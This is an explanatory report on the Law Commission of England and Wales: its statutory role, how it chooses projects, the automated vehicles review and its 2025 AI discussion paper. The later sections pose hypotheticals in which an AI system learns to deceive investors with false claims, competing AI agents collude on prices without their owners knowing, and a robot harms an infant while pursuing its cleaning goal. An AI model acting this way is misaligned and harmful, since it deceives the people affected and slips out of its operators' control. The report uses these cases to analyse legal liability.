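# The Law Commission of England and Wales: its statutory role and how it came to work on AI

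## What the Law Commission is and how it gets its projects

The Law Commission is the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends changes to it. Parliament created it in 1965, alongside a separate commission for Scotland, and gave neither body power to make law or regulate anyone. The Commission gives its advice mostly in reports to ministers, often with a draft statute attached, and the government and Parliament decide whether to act on it. Most of its subjects are ordinary ones, such as wills, business leases and the evidence that juries hear in rape trials. Since 2018 it has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI). It reviewed the law on self-driving vehicles, published a discussion paper on AI and the law in July 2025, and now has projects on liability for defective products and on automated decision-making by public bodies, meaning decisions that algorithms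 or AI systems make wholly or partly.

The Commission cannot choose such subjects on its own, because a law reform project needs a minister's agreement. How a project originates also affects ministers' obligations to the Commission when it reports.

### The body and its duty

Until the 1960s, ministers who wanted advice on reforming English law relied on part-time committees, which they could set up and let lapse. In a 1963 book, *Law Reform Now*, the barrister Gerald Gardiner and his co-editor Andrew Martin called for full-time Law Commissioners with "a high degree of independence". Gardiner became Lord Chancellor a year later, and the Law Commissions Act 1965 followed. The Lord Chancellor was then head of the judiciary, Speaker of the House of Lords and a member of the Cabinet. Today the Lord Chancellor is a party politician who also runs the Ministry of Justice. Sir Terence Etherton, a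 judge who chaired the Commission from 2006 to 2009, tells this history in *Law reform in England and Wales* (2008) and gives the change in the office as one reason later governments were slower to act on the Commission's reports.

Under section 1 of the 1965 Act, the Commission consists of a Chair and four other Commissioners. The Lord Chancellor appoints them for terms of up to five years. The Chair must be a judge of the High Court or the Court of Appeal. Parliament added this requirement in 2007, but by custom the Chair had been a judge before then. A new Chair takes over from Sir Peter Fraser at the end of 2026. The other four Commissioners must have held judicial office, practised law or taught it at a university. Each leads on one field: criminal law, public law and the law in Wales, property and family law, or commercial and common law. According to the Law Commission's *Annual Report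 2025-26* (2026), 83 people worked there at the end of March 2026, about three quarters of them in legal roles. The staff, unlike the Commissioners, are civil servants.

Section 3(1) of the 1965 Act requires the Commission to keep "all the law" of England and Wales under review and to work towards developing and reforming it systematically. This work includes codification (bringing the law on a subject together in one statute), removing anomalies, repealing obsolete statutes and simplifying the law in general. The section does not limit the Commission to particular subjects or to old law, so the Commission has never needed a special mandate to work on AI.

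### Two routes to a project

A programme of law reform is a list of projects that the Commission draws up itself. Section 3(1)(b) requires the Commission to submit these programmes to the Lord Chancellor from time to time. Once the Lord Chancellor approves a programme, section 3(1)(c) requires the Commission to examine the subjects in it and propose reforms. The Lord Chancellor must then lay both the programme and the proposals before Parliament.

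A ministerial reference begins when a government department asks the Commission to look into a legal problem. The statutory basis is section 3(1)(e), which obliges the Commission to give "advice and information" to government departments and to other bodies considering law reform at the government's request. Section 3(1)(ea), which Parliament inserted in 2014, obliges the Commission to do the same for the Welsh Ministers. The Act does not require a reference to be part of a programme or to have the Lord Chancellor's approval.

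In practice, the Commission can decline a department's request, although paragraph (e) reads like an order to answer every one. Etherton wrote that neither the Lord Chancellor nor anyone else can compel it to take on a particular project. In *Independence and Implementation*, Matthew Jolley (2019) agrees, reading the Act as allowing ministers to block a project but not to force one on the Commission. Jolley is the Commission's Head of Legal, so he writes as an insider, though a fairly critical one.

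The two routes have grown more alike since 2010, when the Lord Chancellor and the Commission agreed a Protocol on how they would choose projects and handle the results. The Protocol has separate sections for programme projects and references, but as Jolley notes, their requirements hardly differ in substance. On either route, the minister responsible for the policy area must undertake that there is a "serious intention to take forward law reform" in that area, and must provide staff to liaise with the Commission. A programme project therefore needs the consent of both the Lord Chancellor and the responsible minister. A reference needs only the minister's consent, which is more or less automatic because the minister's department asked for the work.

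### The Fourteenth Programme

The Law Commission consulted the public on its current programme from 24 March to 31 July 2021. It asked which areas of law needed reform and made nineteen suggestions of its own, including one on automated decision-making and another on product liability and emerging technology. It received about 500 submissions covering nearly 200 topics, according to its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025).

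In February 2023 the Commission paused work on the programme, because the government was concentrating on its priorities for the rest of the Parliament and the Commission was fully occupied with existing projects. Work resumed after the general election of July 2024, and the Lord Chancellor laid the finished programme before Parliament on 4 September 2025, nearly eight years after the Thirteenth Programme of December 2017.

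The Commission assessed each candidate against nine criteria:

1. how unsatisfactory the existing law is;
2. the benefits that reform could bring;
3. whether an independent, non-political body is the most suitable one to do the work;
4. whether the Commissioners and staff have the relevant experience, or access to it;
5. whether project-specific funding is available, where that is relevant;
6. the degree of support from government departments;
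7. the priority of the project against other current or potential work;
8. whether it has a Scottish or Northern Irish side that would need the commissions there;
9. whether it has a Welsh side that would need the Welsh Government.

The final list has ten projects. The Ministry of Justice is responsible for five: consent in the criminal law, deeds, the defence of insanity, desecration of a corpse, and public sector automated decision making. The housing ministry is responsible for three: commercial leasehold, the management of housing estates, and ownerless land. The environment department is responsible for agricultural tenancies and the business department for product liability. The topics the Commission left out include the law on data sharing, another of its own suggestions from 2021. People who work with that law had described it as complex and unclear.

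Between the consultation and the programme's publication, six other topics on the 2021 list reached the Commission as ministerial references instead: arbitration, the right of business tenants to renew their leases, conflicts between national laws over digital assets, financial remedies on divorce, contempt of court, and criminal appeals. Some came before the formal pause (the government asked for the criminal appeals review in July 2022) and others after it. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) cites these references as part of the reason the organisation stayed busy without a new programme.

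No department backed the two AI-related suggestions in this way. Automated decision-making and product liability were both on the Commission's list in March 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, but neither became a confirmed project until September 2025. In the programme, the Law Commission calls the product liability project "overdue".

### From selection to statute

Once the Commission takes on a project, it talks informally to specialists and interest groups, and the Commissioners agree a plan and the project's terms. The main public stage is a consultation paper, which sets out the existing law, makes provisional proposals and invites anyone to respond. The team analyses the responses, the Commissioners settle their final policy and, if legislation is needed, specialist drafters called Parliamentary Counsel write a bill (a draft statute). The final report usually contains that bill,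 an analysis of the responses and an assessment of the costs and benefits of reform. Etherton thought it extremely difficult to do all this in under three years. Some work stops earlier, with a scoping paper or a discussion paper that examines whether there is a problem for law reform to solve.

Arbitration, one of the six references, is an example of a project that went from a government request to a law in force. The Ministry of Justice asked for a review of the Arbitration Act 1996 in March 2021. The Commission consulted twice and reported in September 2023. A first bill had not passed when the parliamentary session ended in 2024, and the incoming government introduced another on 18 July. It became law on 24 February 2025 and came into force that August, almost four and a half years after the request.

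That bill went through the House of Lords under a special procedure, open only to Law Commission bills that the main parties support in principle. Members hold the second-reading debate in a committee instead of the whole House, as they normally would. This saves time in the chamber, so a technical bill does not have to compete for time with the government's main legislation. According to the Law Commission, twelve bills have used the procedure since the Lords began a trial of it in 2008.

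### What government must do with a report

Ministers do not have to implement the Commission's recommendations, and until 2009 they had no statutory duty to explain what they had done with its reports. The Law Commission Act 2009 added two sections to the 1965 Act. Section 3A requires the Lord Chancellor to report to Parliament each year on which Law Commission proposals the government has implemented, which it has not, what it plans to do about the rest, and why it has decided to reject any of them. Section 3B provides for the Protocol, to which ministers and the Commission "must have regard", a weaker duty than having to comply with it. In the Protocol the government undertakes to give an interim response within six months of a report and a final one within twelve. Jolley found that departments often met these deadlines, sometimes by saying only that the government was still considering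 the matter.

Section 3A defines a "Law Commission proposal" as either a proposal the Commission formulated under an approved programme (section 3(1)(c)) or one of certain bills that tidy up existing statutes. Read literally, this definition excludes the results of ministerial references, a gap that bears directly on AI. The parallel duty on the Welsh Ministers, in section 3C, by contrast covers any proposal or recommendation for reform in a published Commission report.

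The government does not apply the narrow reading. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) covers work from both routes without distinguishing between them. Its entries include arbitration, the confiscation of criminal proceeds, disabled children's social care and automated vehicles, all of which began as requests from departments. On disabled children's social care, the government also commits to the Protocol's six- and twelve-month deadlines. The inclusion of references in the annual report to Parliament therefore appears to rest more on settled practice than on the wording of section 3A, and a future Lord Chancellor would have an argument for leaving out an awkward one.

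The Ministry of Justice has not published its reports every year. The 2026 report is the tenth, although sixteen reporting years had ended by January 2026. The ninth report covered the year to January 2024 and the tenth covered the year to January 2026, so the year between them has no report of its own.

The reports can also contain little information. In the 2026 edition, the entry under decisions not to implement is "Nil". Yet elsewhere the Ministry of Justice explains that the government does not intend to bring forward the Commission's surrogacy legislation for now, and will not pursue several recommendations on evidence in sexual offence trials. The oldest case on the undecided list is a 2006 report on how landlords can end the leases of tenants who break their terms. Jolley set out how successive Lord Chancellors had told Parliament to expect a decision "early this year", then in 2014,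 2015 and 2016, and then "in due course". The government now has no plans to adopt the report's central proposal, a new termination procedure, but still lists the report as awaiting a decision.

These are the slow cases, and the Commission's overall record is better, according to its figures to 31 March 2026. The figures cover 262 law reform reports, although the categories add up to 263.

| Status of report | Number | Share |
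|---|---|---|
| Implemented in whole or in part, or implementation under way | 171 | 65% |
| Accepted in whole or in part, awaiting implementation | 25 | 10% |
| Accepted, but will not be implemented | 6 | 2% |
| Awaiting a government response | 19 | 7% |
| Rejected | 31 | 12% |
| Superseded | 11 | 4% |

The 65 per cent figure overstates the recent rate of implementation because it includes the Commission's early years, when governments enacted nearly everything. The legal scholar Shona Wilson Stark, whose figures Jolley reproduces, put the rate at 96 per cent for reports from 1965 to 1974, 72 per cent for 1995 to 2004 and 50 per cent for 2005 to 2014. Her numbers do not match the Commission's exactly because she counted partial implementation and the tidying-up bills. Some reports from the last of those decades have since become law, but the decline is still real. Etherton blamed the turnover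 of ministers and the growing volume of government legislation, which left little parliamentary time for anything else. In his first fifteen months as Chair, he dealt with four junior ministers.

### How independent the Commission is

The 1965 Act neither guarantees the Commission's independence nor uses the word "independent", though the Commission and most people who write about it do. New Zealand's equivalent statute requires its commission to act independently, and Malawi's constitution protects its law commission from outside direction, as Jolley points out. In England and Wales, the Lord Chancellor appoints the Commissioners and their staff and approves the programmes, and most of the Commission's money comes through the Lord Chancellor's department.

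Defenders of the Commission's independence point out that it is a separate body that only Parliament can abolish, and that it has a senior judge at its head, who does not answer to ministers. Jolley distinguishes between the choice of subject, which government can veto, and the conclusions, over which it has no say. Under a 2015 agreement with the Commission, the Ministry of Justice has "no involvement in the exercise of the Commissioners' judgement". Jolley also thinks some veto is sensible for a publicly funded adviser, since without one the Commission could spend years on reports that no government would read. The critics he cites mostly accept his distinction but complain that the veto has become too strong.

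The Protocol has critics. Sir James Munby, who chaired the Commission when the Protocol was new, said in 2011 that it raised "questions that go to the soul of the Law Commission". Stark argued that the 2009 reforms put too much weight on quick implementation and so endangered the Commission's freedom to take up neglected areas of law. The "serious intention" undertaking has to come from the minister responsible for the policy area, who may know little about law reform and may leave the post within a year. If several departments share responsibility for a subject, there may be nobody to give the undertaking. This is an obvious risk for AI, which concerns nearly every department.

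Sentencing law is a good example for the critics, because a test meant to filter out hopeless projects delayed one that succeeded. The Commission wanted to simplify sentencing law in its Eleventh Programme, in 2011, but the Lord Chancellor refused support. The project was included in the next programme, the Commission reported in 2018, and Parliament enacted the result in 2020.

According to Jolley, the Commission answers that it accepted the Protocol voluntarily. Fewer of its recommendations were becoming law, and the Commissioners judged it better to give up some freedom than to become irrelevant. But Jolley doubts that the undertaking does much to improve implementation, and suggests there may be better ways to do so.

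Funding is the more serious worry, because the Commission had no choice about it. During the 2010s the Ministry of Justice cut its core grant, and the Commission made up the difference by charging departments for projects. These fees brought in £200,000 in 2010, against a budget of about £4 million, and were forecast to bring in £1.8 million in 2018-19, when total spending was roughly the same. Sir David Bean, then Chair, told MPs that the Commission was in danger of becoming "like a barrister waiting for the next brief". In a 2019 review, the Ministry defended the arrangement by arguing that departments would pay only for reforms they meant to carry out. Jolley's counterexample is the Commission's project on unmarried couples who separate, which a department paid for. The Commission reported in 2007, and more than a decade later the government had given no final response, although it had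 implemented three core-funded reports from 2006.

The Law Commission has since become less dependent on departments for funding. In 2018-19 its core funding covered little more than half of its running costs. In 2025-26 it covered about 77 per cent, or £5.16 million of £6.69 million, not counting the cost of its offices. Departments paid in more that year than the Commission expected, and it returned £577,000 to the Ministry. Bean's warning applies less today than it did in 2018, but the Commission still depends partly on departments. Available project funding and departmental support are still two of the nine criteria for selecting projects, and in its latest accounts the Commission still warns against relying too heavily on "volatile income streams".

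## From computer crime to the automated vehicles review

The Law Commission had worked on computer law for almost thirty years before it turned to self-driving vehicles. Its 1989 report on computer misuse followed a case in which the House of Lords cleared two men who had used other people's passwords to get into British Telecom's Prestel service, because the law of forgery did not cover what they had done. The Commission recommended new offences of gaining unauthorised access to a computer and altering its contents, and Parliament created them in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. *Automated Vehicles* (2018), the consultation paper that opened the Commission's joint review with the Scottish Law Commission, provisionally concluded that these offences were adequate for dealing with people who hack into automated vehicles.

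The Commission's work on computer evidence has aged less well. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed criminal courts to admit a computer record only with proof that the computer had been working properly. In its 1997 report on hearsay, the Commission recommended repealing the section, partly because most errors come from data entry rather than the machine. Parliament did so in 1999, and courts returned to a common law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The Post Office then prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters using figures from its faulty Horizon accounting system. Critics of the presumption argue that defendants who could not see inside Horizon had little chance of producing such evidence. Repeal only partly explains the wrongful convictions, since the Post Office also failed to disclose faults, and under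 section 69 a statement from someone familiar with the system had often been enough.

Three of the fourteen projects in the Law Commission's *Thirteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2017) concerned emerging technology: electronic signatures, smart contracts (contracts in computer code that carry out their own terms) and automated vehicles. The Commission later concluded that existing law was largely adequate for the first two. For digital assets, according to the Ministry of Justice, it recommended legislation confirming that things such as crypto-tokens can be property even though they are neither physical objects nor legal rights like debts. A short bill to that effect became law in December 2025. The Commission's 2022 report on intimate image abuse, which covered deepfakes, led to four new offences of sharing or threatening to share intimate images.

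These projects all dealt with technology that people were already using. The automated vehicles review was the first time a government had asked either the Law Commission or the Scottish Law Commission to adapt the law to circumstances that, in their words, "(in the main) do not yet exist".

### Who asked for the review and who paid

The request came from the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), which the government set up in 2015 as a joint unit of the transport and business departments. The project was also in the Thirteenth Programme, so it came by both routes, and the Lord Chancellor must report on it to Parliament even on the narrow reading of section 3A.

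The Law Commission expected to pay for most of the programme from its shrinking core budget, and it planned to start eight of the fourteen projects only "as and when resources allow". The automated vehicles project was due to start in February 2018 and take three years. In the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022), the transport minister Trudy Harrison said that her department had funded the report.

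The sponsor had an interest in the subject. According to the programme entry, the review would "directly support the Government's aims" of keeping the UK among the best places to develop and use automated vehicles. The terms of reference included who counts as the driver, how to divide civil and criminal responsibility between a person and a system, and how to protect other road users, but not whether automation was desirable. The government kept responsibility for data protection, cybersecurity and land use.

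The Scottish Law Commission took part because the subject concerns both sides of the border and some of the relevant law is different in Scotland. The main road traffic statutes are reserved to the UK Parliament and apply throughout Great Britain. But Scotland has its own law of civil wrongs and general criminal law, and the Scottish Parliament controls the regulation of taxis and buses. Neither Commission could make recommendations for Northern Ireland.

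### Three consultations and a report

| Paper | Date | Main subject | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2018 | Safety, criminal and civil liability, adapting road rules | 178 |
| Second | October 2019 | Passenger services without a driver | 109 |
| Third | December 2020 | A complete regulatory scheme | 117 |

In the first paper, the Commissions asked 46 questions, including whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement, break the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. In the second, they proposed a licensing system only for driverless passenger services. Many respondents said that separating these from freight services and private vehicles would be too complicated in practice, so the Commissions switched to one licensing scheme for every vehicle that travels without a responsible person on board.

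The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission published their final report, *Automated Vehicles*, on 26 January 2022, about ten months later than planned. It contains 75 recommendations but, unlike most Law Commission reports, no draft bill. The Commissions left more to regulators and later policymakers than they would have in a mature industry, because they expected some of their guesses about the technology to be wrong.

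### Replacing the driver

Road traffic law is written for human drivers. They must obey the speed limit, stop at red lights and take due care, and the police prosecute those who do not. If software does the driving and nobody needs to watch the road, these rules have no suitable person to apply to.

When software drives and a human supervises, the human may fail to notice a hazard. In their summary of *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the two Commissions cite research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to perform it. People whose attention has wandered cannot respond well, and the Commissions thought it wrong to blame them for missing a hazard. They wanted a sharp legal line between systems that assist a driver and systems that replace one.

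Under the statutory test, a feature counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally even when no individual is monitoring the vehicle, its surroundings or the way it drives. German law expects the user to react to "obvious circumstances", and French law expects the user to react to emergency vehicles. The Commissions rejected such exceptions because a user who is allowed to stop watching may be deaf or listening to loud music. A self-driving feature need not cope with every event, but if it meets a flood it cannot handle, it must recognise the problem and either hand over control or stop safely.

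A government agency would apply the test in a process called authorisation. A vehicle would still need technical approval before it went on sale. The agency would then decide, feature by feature, whether the vehicle may drive itself, in what conditions, and with or without a person in the driving seat. For example, a car might need someone in the driving seat for its motorway feature but not for its parking feature.

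The manufacturer or software developer that applies for authorisation would become the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), the company responsible for how the vehicle drives. It would have to be of good repute and have enough money to organise a recall. It would also submit a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, like those nuclear and oil companies already prepare. After the sale, it would have to update the software as road rules change and give data to regulators and insurers.

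The person in the driving seat would become a user-in-charge, with immunity from prosecution for offences arising from how the vehicle drives, including speeding and dangerous driving. A user-in-charge would still have to hold a licence, stay sober and awake, insure the vehicle, secure the load and make sure children wear seat belts. Anyone who tampers with the system to make it work where it was not designed to would lose the immunity.

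A transition demand is the vehicle's signal to the user-in-charge to take over. The Commissions set three conditions for it:

1. The signal must include something the user can feel, such as a vibration, as well as sights and sounds.
2. It must leave enough time for the user to grasp the situation. Reviews suggested that ten seconds may be adequate, but the evidence was unclear.
3. If the user does nothing, the vehicle must reduce the danger, at least by coming to a controlled stop in its lane.

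The immunity ends when the time runs out. A user who takes over becomes the driver but has a defence for trouble the system caused. For example, if the vehicle has just turned the wrong way into a one-way street, the new driver commits no offence if they drive as well as a competent and careful person could in that position.

Some vehicles would have no user-in-charge. A licensed operator would oversee them, usually from a remote control room. Its staff would respond when a vehicle broke down, crashed or met something it could not handle, but they would not watch the road continuously. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission warned that operators must have enough staff for the worst days rather than average ones. They pointed to the flash floods, queues at petrol stations and motorway protests of 2021, each of which could have left many vehicles needing help at once.

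If a vehicle broke a traffic rule while driving itself, an in-use regulator would look for the cause and try to prevent a repeat. Its powers would range from issuing an informal warning to withdrawing the authorisation. A separate specialist body would investigate serious collisions, mainly to learn from them.

### One red light, two outcomes

Suppose a car has a self-driving feature authorised for city streets with a user-in-charge. The car runs a red light while the feature is on and the user is looking out of the side window. A camera records it and the police write to the registered keeper, who replies that the car was driving itself. The car's record of when the feature was on can confirm this. The user has committed no offence, so the police pass the case to the in-use regulator, which asks the ASDE what happened. The ASDE would not automatically receive a fixed penalty as a human driver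 would. If a software update had made the cameras misread the signal, the regulator could order a correction across the whole fleet, which would improve safety more than a fine. If the car had hit someone, the insurer would pay the victim without proof of fault, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018.

Now suppose the car had issued a transition demand well before the junction, the user had ignored it, and the car had run the light after the time to respond ran out. Under the Commissions' scheme, the user would have taken on a driver's legal responsibilities by then and would be liable for the offence. Ignoring the demand is not itself a crime, so if the car had parked safely and legally at the roadside, there would have been no offence to prosecute.

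This second case also shows a weak point, because a car should be stopping, rather than crossing junctions, when its user has not answered a transition demand. In its response to the report, the Department for Transport (2022) said it intended to protect the user from prosecution if the vehicle failed to perform the expected manoeuvre at the end of a transition demand. Under that approach, the inattentive user could escape liability for the red light, and the ASDE would come under scrutiny instead. This seems fairer, since the user could reasonably have relied on the car to stop.

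### How safe is safe enough?

Respondents to the third consultation agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers, but disagreed on how much safer. Some thought a margin of 5 to 10 per cent was enough. They argued that such vehicles would save lives at once and that the technology would improve with use. Waiting for near-perfect vehicles, in their view, would mean accepting preventable deaths.

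Others wanted a much larger margin. They pointed out that the public wants bad drivers who cause deaths to be punished, and would hardly tolerate a machine that drove like them. The choice of comparison also matters, because buses are much safer than motor vehicles in general. An automated bus could be safer than the average vehicle but more dangerous than a conventional bus. Total casualties could also fall while casualties among pedestrians, cyclists or horse riders rose.

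The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission declined to choose a figure for the acceptable level of risk, which they called "essentially a political question". They recommended that the transport secretary publish a safety standard, against which the regulator would measure actual performance. As a minimum, they said, automated driving should cause fewer deaths and injuries than human driving in Britain, since nobody in the consultation had argued that economic benefits could justify more road injuries.

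Parliament went further in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Section 2 requires ministers to frame their safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improve road safety in Great Britain overall. This is a stricter comparison than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or reckless. It is also harder to measure, because accident statistics cover all drivers and there is no ready figure for the careful ones.

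### Who should take the blame?

Critics could object that a no-blame system treats companies more gently than people. A human driver who stops in a box junction could expect a £130 fine, while a company whose software made the same mistake would discuss it with a regulator. The Commissions replied that learning from errors prevents more of them than imposing penalties designed for individuals. This approach works only if companies tell the truth, so the Commissions proposed a duty of candour, which would make it a crime for an ASDE or operator to withhold safety information from the regulator or mislead it.

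In the first version of this proposal, the Commissions suggested making directors and similar officers liable for their neglect. Developers objected that this could cover directors who had little to do with safety and miss the engineers who knew most about it. In the final version, the definition of a senior manager includes people who play a significant role in managing safety assurance, but prosecutors would have to prove that a manager consented to the offence or deliberately ignored it. The person who signs the safety case faces a stricter rule and must show that they took reasonable precautions.

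A more serious offence would apply if concealment led to death or serious injury. Proving the link could be difficult, since a company might hide a test result years before the crash. The Commissions therefore proposed requiring proof only that the hidden information indicated a greater risk of a certain type of incident, and that an incident of that type then killed or seriously injured someone. A company that hid poor results from night-time tests with cyclists and pedestrians would be liable if its car hit a tree in the dark for the same reason it had done poorly in the tests, and the occupants died. The offence would not cover a death in daylight.

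The Department for Transport supported the candour offences but moved somewhat away from the no-blame approach. The Commissions would have allowed sanctions for traffic infractions only with proof that the self-driving feature caused them. The department thought this would often be impossible to prove in the early years, and preferred to allow sanctions whenever there was evidence that the vehicle had been driving itself. It also wanted to penalise an ASDE whose lack of due diligence had led to an incident. Both changes partly address the complaint about leniency, but a company that expects a penalty has more reason to be guarded when the regulator asks what went wrong.

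The Commissions left the 2018 Act's compensation rules largely alone, calling them "good enough for now". After paying a victim, an insurer may try to recover the money from the manufacturer under product liability law, but it is unclear how that law applies to software. The Commissions therefore asked the government, in Recommendation 71, to review product liability for all new technologies. The department called the issue "very important" but promised only to discuss it across government.

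### From report to statute

The department responded in August 2022, within the Protocol's twelve-month limit, and accepted most of the recommendations. It planned to include them in a wider Transport Bill, but the government instead introduced a separate bill in November 2023. The Automated Vehicles Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024, two days before the announcement of a general election that caused several other bills to fail.

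The Act keeps the main structure of the report: authorisation, the ASDE, the user-in-charge, transition demands, licensed operators and the duty of candour. The Department for Transport had set out several adjustments in its response:

- An authorisation could carry conditions. A vehicle without enough evidence of safety in the dark, for example, could still receive permission to drive itself by day.
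- The new offences of marketing a driver-assistance system as self-driving would protect the people who use vehicles and would not cover sales between businesses.
- The panel advising on access for older and disabled passengers would exist without a statutory basis, although the Commissions had wanted one.

The last change makes the panel easier for a future minister to abolish.

After royal assent, much of the scheme's detail still had to be set in secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. The Ministry of Justice reported in February 2026 that CCAV had consulted during 2025 on the safety principles, protected marketing terms and permits for automated passenger services. It planned to put rules on marketing and passenger permits before Parliament in 2026, consult further on the safety principles and the wider framework that year, and finish implementing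 the Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the full authorisation system is still not in force in December 2026, so the user-in-charge's immunity, which depends on authorisation, has not yet protected anyone.

In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver to spring 2026, ahead of the full scheme. The permits for these services grew out of the Commissions' recommendation for interim permits, which were meant to gather evidence before permanent rules were written. CIHT, the professional body for highways and transportation, has argued in its response on the new framework that these services should strengthen public transport, for example by carrying people to and from stations, and not take passengers from buses. It also wants the licensing process to consider the services' effect on walking and cycling.

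## The 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law

The automated vehicles review, which a government department requested and funded, covered one use of AI. On 31 July 2025 the Commission published *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper on AI in general, with a main text of 23 pages. It surveys problems in private, criminal and public law but proposes no reforms. The Commission calls it "intentionally high-level" and a step towards finding the areas that most need reform.

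The central team consisted of a manager, a research assistant and the lead lawyer, Michael Workman, who was on secondment from the law firm Steptoe. The paper makes no recommendations, so using a secondee from private practice raises fewer questions about independence than it otherwise would.

### A paper without a sponsor

The Commission has not stated the legal basis for this work, but it is most likely the general duty to keep the law under review, which does not require a minister's consent. The paper was not part of a programme of law reform, and no department announced a reference. Neither the paper nor the accompanying announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, names a sponsor. The Commission's latest annual report presents the paper as an example of "scanning for issues affecting society", alongside a scoping paper on agricultural law in Wales.

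If so, the Commission could choose the subject itself because the paper was not a full project. But the government was free to ignore the paper. No minister had undertaken to take reform forward, and the paper contains no recommendations to accept or reject, so the Protocol's deadlines do not apply and section 3A does not require the Lord Chancellor to report to Parliament on what happened to it.

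### Autonomy and liability gaps

Modern AI systems learn from data, whereas older ones followed rules that their programmers wrote. The Law Commission traces most of the legal difficulty to two resulting features: autonomy, the ability to complete a task with little or no human control, and adaptiveness, the ability to learn and so change behaviour over time. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks) might book a holiday by negotiating with a hotel's AI agent. More worryingly, the agents of two competing companies might collude on prices without either company knowing.

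People and companies are autonomous and adaptive too, but they can be sued and prosecuted. An AI system has no legal personality, so only a person or company can be liable for harm it causes. If none is, there is a liability gap. The Commission says such gaps are possible, and more likely with highly autonomous systems, but does not claim to have found one in practice.

One possible source is causation. A claimant in negligence must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach of duty and was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of it. If nobody knows why a system behaved as it did, the "but for" test may be hard to meet. The defendant may also argue that the system's unpredicted behaviour was an intervening cause, an unconnected event that breaks the chain between the breach and the harm.

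### The robot and the infant

Suppose a company sells a robot that cleans homes without supervision. Its designers built it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. It met every applicable standard and hurt nobody in a huge number of tests. While cleaning one home, it injures an infant. Nobody can tell whether it mistook the infant for rubbish or worked out that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

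The company's obvious defence, that it could not have foreseen the injury, would probably fail. In negligence, even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted exactly how the harm would occur. A machine that moves around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant for some reason or other. The Commission also sees a difficulty with the test, because if people expect adaptive systems to do unexpected things, perhaps all the harm these systems cause is foreseeable. Foreseeability would then no longer limit liability.

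A negligence claim requires a failure to take reasonable care as well as foreseeable harm. A company that took every reasonable precaution has not breached its duty. If the same is true of everyone else who helped to build or sell the robot, the infant has no claim in negligence against any of them.

The Commission concedes that this gap may not be a defect in the law. People often cause harm without being liable for it, and a careful human cleaner who hurt a child in an unavoidable accident would not be negligent either. The law needs to fill the gap only if the purposes of liability require someone to pay.

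The robot example also leaves out product liability. The robot is a physical product, so the family might be able to claim from its producer by proving a defect rather than fault. The Commission's doubts about product liability concern AI sold purely as software. Parliament can also create a right to compensation without fault, as it did for people injured by automated vehicles.

### False statements to investors

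Many crimes require a guilty state of mind, which an AI system's user may not have. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, a person commits an offence by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement if they intend it to induce someone to enter an investment agreement or are reckless about whether it will. In the Commission's example, a company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors, and no employee checks the messages. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign if it makes false claims about the company's products, and it starts making them.

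Prosecutors cannot charge the system. To convict the company, they must generally attribute a person's state of mind to it. At common law, that person must represent the company's "directing mind and will". For certain economic crimes, a 2023 statute also allows prosecutors to rely on a senior manager. The Commission assumes for the sake of argument that the system's statements count as the company's own. Even so, knowledge is hard to prove because nobody at the company read the messages.

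A defendant is reckless only if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably decide to take it. The company knew that the system was writing to investors. But it may not have foreseen that the system would send them false statements, or may have reasonably thought this very unlikely after careful testing. In either case the company has not committed the offence, although the system's messages deceived investors into signing.

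The point about knowledge is convincing, but the one about recklessness is weaker. Elsewhere in the paper, the Commission says it is well known that AI systems make up facts, and insists that lawyers check every case an AI system cites. A jury might infer that a company sending unchecked financial claims to investors was aware of the same risk. The Commission also cites the legal academic M. Dsouza, who thinks criminal law can cope with AI at least in the medium term.

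### Many companies, one injured patient

One company may collect the training data, another may train a general-purpose model, and others may adapt it, build software around it and sell it. Some of these companies may be abroad. In the Commission's example, a healthcare provider orders a diagnostic system. A contractor adapts an existing model with data that a specialist firm has prepared, and a software developer builds the rest.

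If the system harms a patient, the provider probably owed the patient a duty of care. But if the provider used the system exactly as intended, it may not have been negligent. The firm that prepared the data never dealt with the patient, yet it may have had much more influence on the diagnosis than the provider did. It is unclear whether that firm, or the original model's developer, owed the patient any duty.

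Courts have dealt with long supply chains before. *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, established that a manufacturer can owe a duty to a consumer it has never met. Proof may be the greater obstacle for the patient. The developer may claim that the relevant data are trade secrets. The barrister Louise Hooper rejected that argument in evidence to MPs and peers, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), because the commercial courts deal with confidential material all the time. Even if the data are disclosed, expert evidence on a complex system is expensive, and the patient may not be able to afford it.

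### Why opacity matters in public law

Some AI systems are opaque because their owners keep the details secret. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case from 2016, an offender challenged a sentence based partly on a score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the likelihood of reoffending. Its method was a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence, partly because the score was not the only basis for it. Disclosure solves only part of the problem, because even the designers of a large model often cannot explain a particular output.

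English public law requires a public body to consider every relevant factor and no irrelevant ones. In an application for a spousal visa, the couple's relationship is relevant and the applicant's hair colour is not. If an official decided the case, a court can compare the official's explanation with the file. If an opaque system decided it, the court may see the application and the result without being able to tell which facts affected the result. Showing that the system ignored a particular fact is especially hard. The system's own explanation is another output and may not describe how it reached the decision.

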